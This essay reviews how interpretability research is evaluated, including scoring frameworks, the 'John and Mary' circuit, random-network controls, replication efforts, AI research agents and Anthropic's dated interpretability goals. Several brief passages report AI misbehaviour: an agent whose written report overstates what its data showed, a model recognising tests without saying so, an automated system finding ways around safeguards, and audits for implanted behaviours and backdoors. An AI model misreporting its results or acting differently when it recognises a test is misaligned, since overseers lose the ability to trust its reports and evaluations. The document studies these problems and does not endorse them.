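Barez and colleagues think that results are hard to compare because researchers score each method in its own way. They judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by reconstruction, circuits by faithfulness, and steering directions by how much behaviour changes, although people use all three to steer models. In November 2026 they proposed five dimensions on which to judge every method:

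- Attribution faithfulness: whether the importance a method assigns to a part matches the effect of intervening on that part.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for.
- Stability: whether the finding survives new random seeds, settings and wordings.
- Causal validity: whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it.
- Human interpretability: whether people with the explanation predict the model's behaviour, or fix its errors, better than people without it.

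In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that interpretability claims have three properties. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that it holds across runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate failures nobody has seen yet.

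They illustrate this with an imaginary model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". One neuron determines the masculine form, and in the training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from the profession, but if it represents "male", the neuron is no evidence of bias. Repeating the experiment on the training text can't settle which interpretation is right, because both fit that text equally well. To choose between them, researchers need sentences where only one of the two descriptions applies, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

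Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods, and none met all three criteria.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they don't cover circuits. Probes do comparatively well here, but many would fail the other standard's test of causal validity, because a probe can read information that the model never uses. Lee and colleagues also don't require that a person can follow the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's explanations may be as incomprehensible as the networks themselves, so they could meet Lee and colleagues' standard but fail the other one on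 human interpretability.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask why we should prefer one explanation to another. They compare interpretability methods by their explanatory virtues, properties such as simplicity that count in an explanation's favour. This helps when two rival explanations do well on all five dimensions. However, Barez and colleagues consider the framework largely conceptual, and people who weigh the virtues differently may choose different explanations.

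Fazl Barez is an author of the five-dimension framework, Lee's paper and Lan's paper, so the agreement among these proposals is only weak evidence of a consensus in the field.

### Applying the five dimensions to one circuit

The "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small is a good test case because so many researchers have re-examined it.

| Dimension | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Wang and colleagues measured the effects of heads by patching and did not rely on gradient estimates | Good |
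| Completeness | The circuit keeps 87% of the score gap, but some removals affect it and the full model very differently | Partial |
| Stability | The score depends on the type of ablation and varies widely between prompts | Poor |
| Causal validity | The circuit is largely sufficient on its own, but ablating its three name movers lowers the gap by only 5% | Mixed |
| Human interpretability | The researchers used the circuit to predict a new kind of error, though someone could have found it without the circuit | Promising |

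The evidence therefore supports the claim that these heads account for much of the model's behavior on these sentence templates, but not that they are the whole mechanism.

The example also reveals weaknesses in the proposed measures. Barez and colleagues define two of them as

necessity = 1 − (score with the parts ablated / normal score)

sufficiency = score with only the parts left running / normal score.

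The name movers contribute much of the model's performance in a normal run, but their necessity score is only 0.05 because of the backup heads. The sufficiency score includes whatever performance the model retains with everything ablated, a flaw that normalised faithfulness corrects.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics may be equally valid and that any pass mark still needs calibration. They also warn that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies, especially since the last requires experiments with people.

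### Finding patterns where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT with all its weights randomized. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for patterns in the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In 240 such tests, about 12 will pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by 240, to about 0.02%, would remove most of these false findings.

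This kind of correction doesn't solve the harder cases, where the result is well above chance but no better than in a random network. Random weights can still pass on information about which words are in the text. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on a trained model and 70% on a random copy, where guessing would give 50%. Training then accounts for only 10 of the 30 points above chance. When the researchers compared probes on trained and random networks in this way, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. Researchers can answer narrower questions with other controls, such as randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained version.

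Beating a random network is a low bar, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems:

- The result varies with the seed, dataset or settings.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The measurement doesn't concern the claim, as when a successful probe serves as evidence that the model uses a concept.

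Repeated runs and corrections for multiple tests help when results vary, and random networks help expose measurements that don't support the claim. These methods help little when several explanations fit. For probes and SAEs, the paper recommends restricting the allowed explanations, for instance by limiting their complexity. For circuits, where redundant routes can each produce the behaviour, it recommends more targeted interventions.

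Circuits can also change with small experimental choices. To measure this for different wordings of a prompt, Barez and colleagues propose

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across wordings / average squared effect).

If intervening on a circuit has an effect of 3 with one wording and −1 with another, the consistency is 0.2. With effects of 3 and 1 it is 0.8, a high score even though one effect is three times the other. Researchers should therefore publish the separate effects as well as the score.

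### Replication and continuous review

Researchers have repeated one another's work on circuit tracing, the J-lens and SAE probes. But we can't use these cases to estimate what share of published results would replicate, because researchers chose which ones to repeat. Estimating that share would require a random sample of claims, with the criteria for success fixed in advance. Second Look Research, a project that Lan and colleagues mention, aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place.

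Much criticism appears only in forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers may not find it. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where anyone could attach replications, failed experiments and objections to a claim at any time. Points that proved useful would become guidelines, which people could keep revising. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

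This record could be the most valuable part. Miller and colleagues found that the "John and Mary" circuit's score depended on the type of ablation. With such a record, people could then have found every later paper that relied on the original score. The idea has precedents in biology and medicine, where researchers already share rules for reporting experiments and grading evidence.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be less useful without active participation, but checking someone else's result usually earns less credit than publishing a new one. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The platform is still a proposal, and there is no evidence yet that it would catch errors faster than the scattered discussions do.

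### AI agents as researchers

Researchers now use AI agents for much of this experimental work. Algorithms can already find which parts belong to a circuit, but *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining what the parts do still largely requires people. The system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* attempts this step with a research agent that designs and runs experiments on one part of a circuit at a time, using each result to revise its hypothesis.

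Its explanations seemed competitive with those of human experts, but the comparison is unreliable because the underlying model may have memorized the published answers. So the researchers also propose a measure based on whether parts function similarly, which doesn't need an expert's answer. They describe this as a first step that leaves some of the problems unsolved.

An agent's report can also contradict its own data. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests agents on ten well-known interpretability results, including induction heads, and on open-ended projects where they choose their own hypotheses. Separate AI evaluators run the code and check the results against the written conclusions. In one attempt at the "John and Mary" task, the agent wrote that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which the evaluator judged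 worse than random. Someone who read only the report would have missed the problem, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

Other measured results are also mixed. Agents' descriptions of neurons worked better for identifying passages that activate a neuron than for replacing its activations, and the agents in AuditBench often failed to follow up on accurate clues.

Producing hypotheses faster doesn't by itself make the conclusions more reliable. Suppose agents propose 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are right, and a test passes 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It will pass 40 right hypotheses and about 48 wrong ones. With ten times as many hypotheses and the same proportion of them right, there would be ten times as many false findings, and the share of accepted hypotheses that are right would remain below half.

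A second test with the same error rates would leave 32 right hypotheses and about two wrong ones, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. Agents could speed up this validation, since they can easily rerun code, change seeds and compare conclusions with logs. But a second agent that uses the same prompts and ablation as the first may well repeat its mistakes. Someone still has to think of a rival explanation and find an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Agents may learn to do this well, but so far there is much stronger evidence that they can run experiments than that they can choose decisive ones.

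### Targets with dates and prizes

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most". A reasonable test would be a blinded audit of a mix of healthy models and models with problems that arose in ordinary training. Investigators using interpretability tools would have to find well over half of the problems, with few false alarms.

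By that standard, Anthropic had not met the target by December 2026. Even on implanted behaviours, the best tool in AuditBench had a success rate of only 58%, and it worked by prompting. Anthropic had no warning from its own audits of misalignment as severe as in the Mythos 5 incident. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the company has about 12 months left. Amodei separately bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, so missing the earlier target wouldn't settle that bet.

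In its safety roadmap, Anthropic set the more modest goal of using interpretability in its alignment assessments to give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by 1 October 2026 (*Previous goals*, 2026). The company was only moderately confident about this part of the goal, partly because applying interpretability to a new model could take longer than the time available before release. The clearest evidence of success would come from running the same assessment with and without interpretability tools, then counting the confirmed problems found only with the tools.

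Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October without declaring it complete. It reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, included evidence from interpretability. That shows Anthropic uses the tools, but not how much they add. The discovery that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests without saying so is a good example of what they can add, and one such example might satisfy the goal's loose wording. Anthropic also said it had tested its alignment arguments on model organisms less extensively than intended.

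Anthropic did declare another goal complete, and that one was much easier to judge because it involved a direct comparison with people, which the interpretability goal lacked. An automated system had to match or exceed outside participants at finding ways around the company's safeguards, and it equalled or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets dated goals for security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, but none for interpretability or alignment. It is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

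Martian, an interpretability company where Lan and several co-authors work, offered a $1 million prize for research that makes explanations more general, useful, complete and scalable. The prize focuses on models that write code, because people can run the code and check whether it works. Martian wants benchmarks with known mechanisms, comparisons against simple methods that perform well, and tests that an intervention doesn't break behaviour it should leave alone.

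The prize has no fixed technical threshold, so an award would mainly show that the judges found the work valuable. A more informative result would be a method that finds hidden backdoors in code models better than probes or prompting, including in programming languages that its developers never used. The application deadline was 1 February 2026, and by early December there was no prominent announcement of a winner. This is weak evidence about the quality of the research, since Martian could also spend the money on grants for unfinished work.
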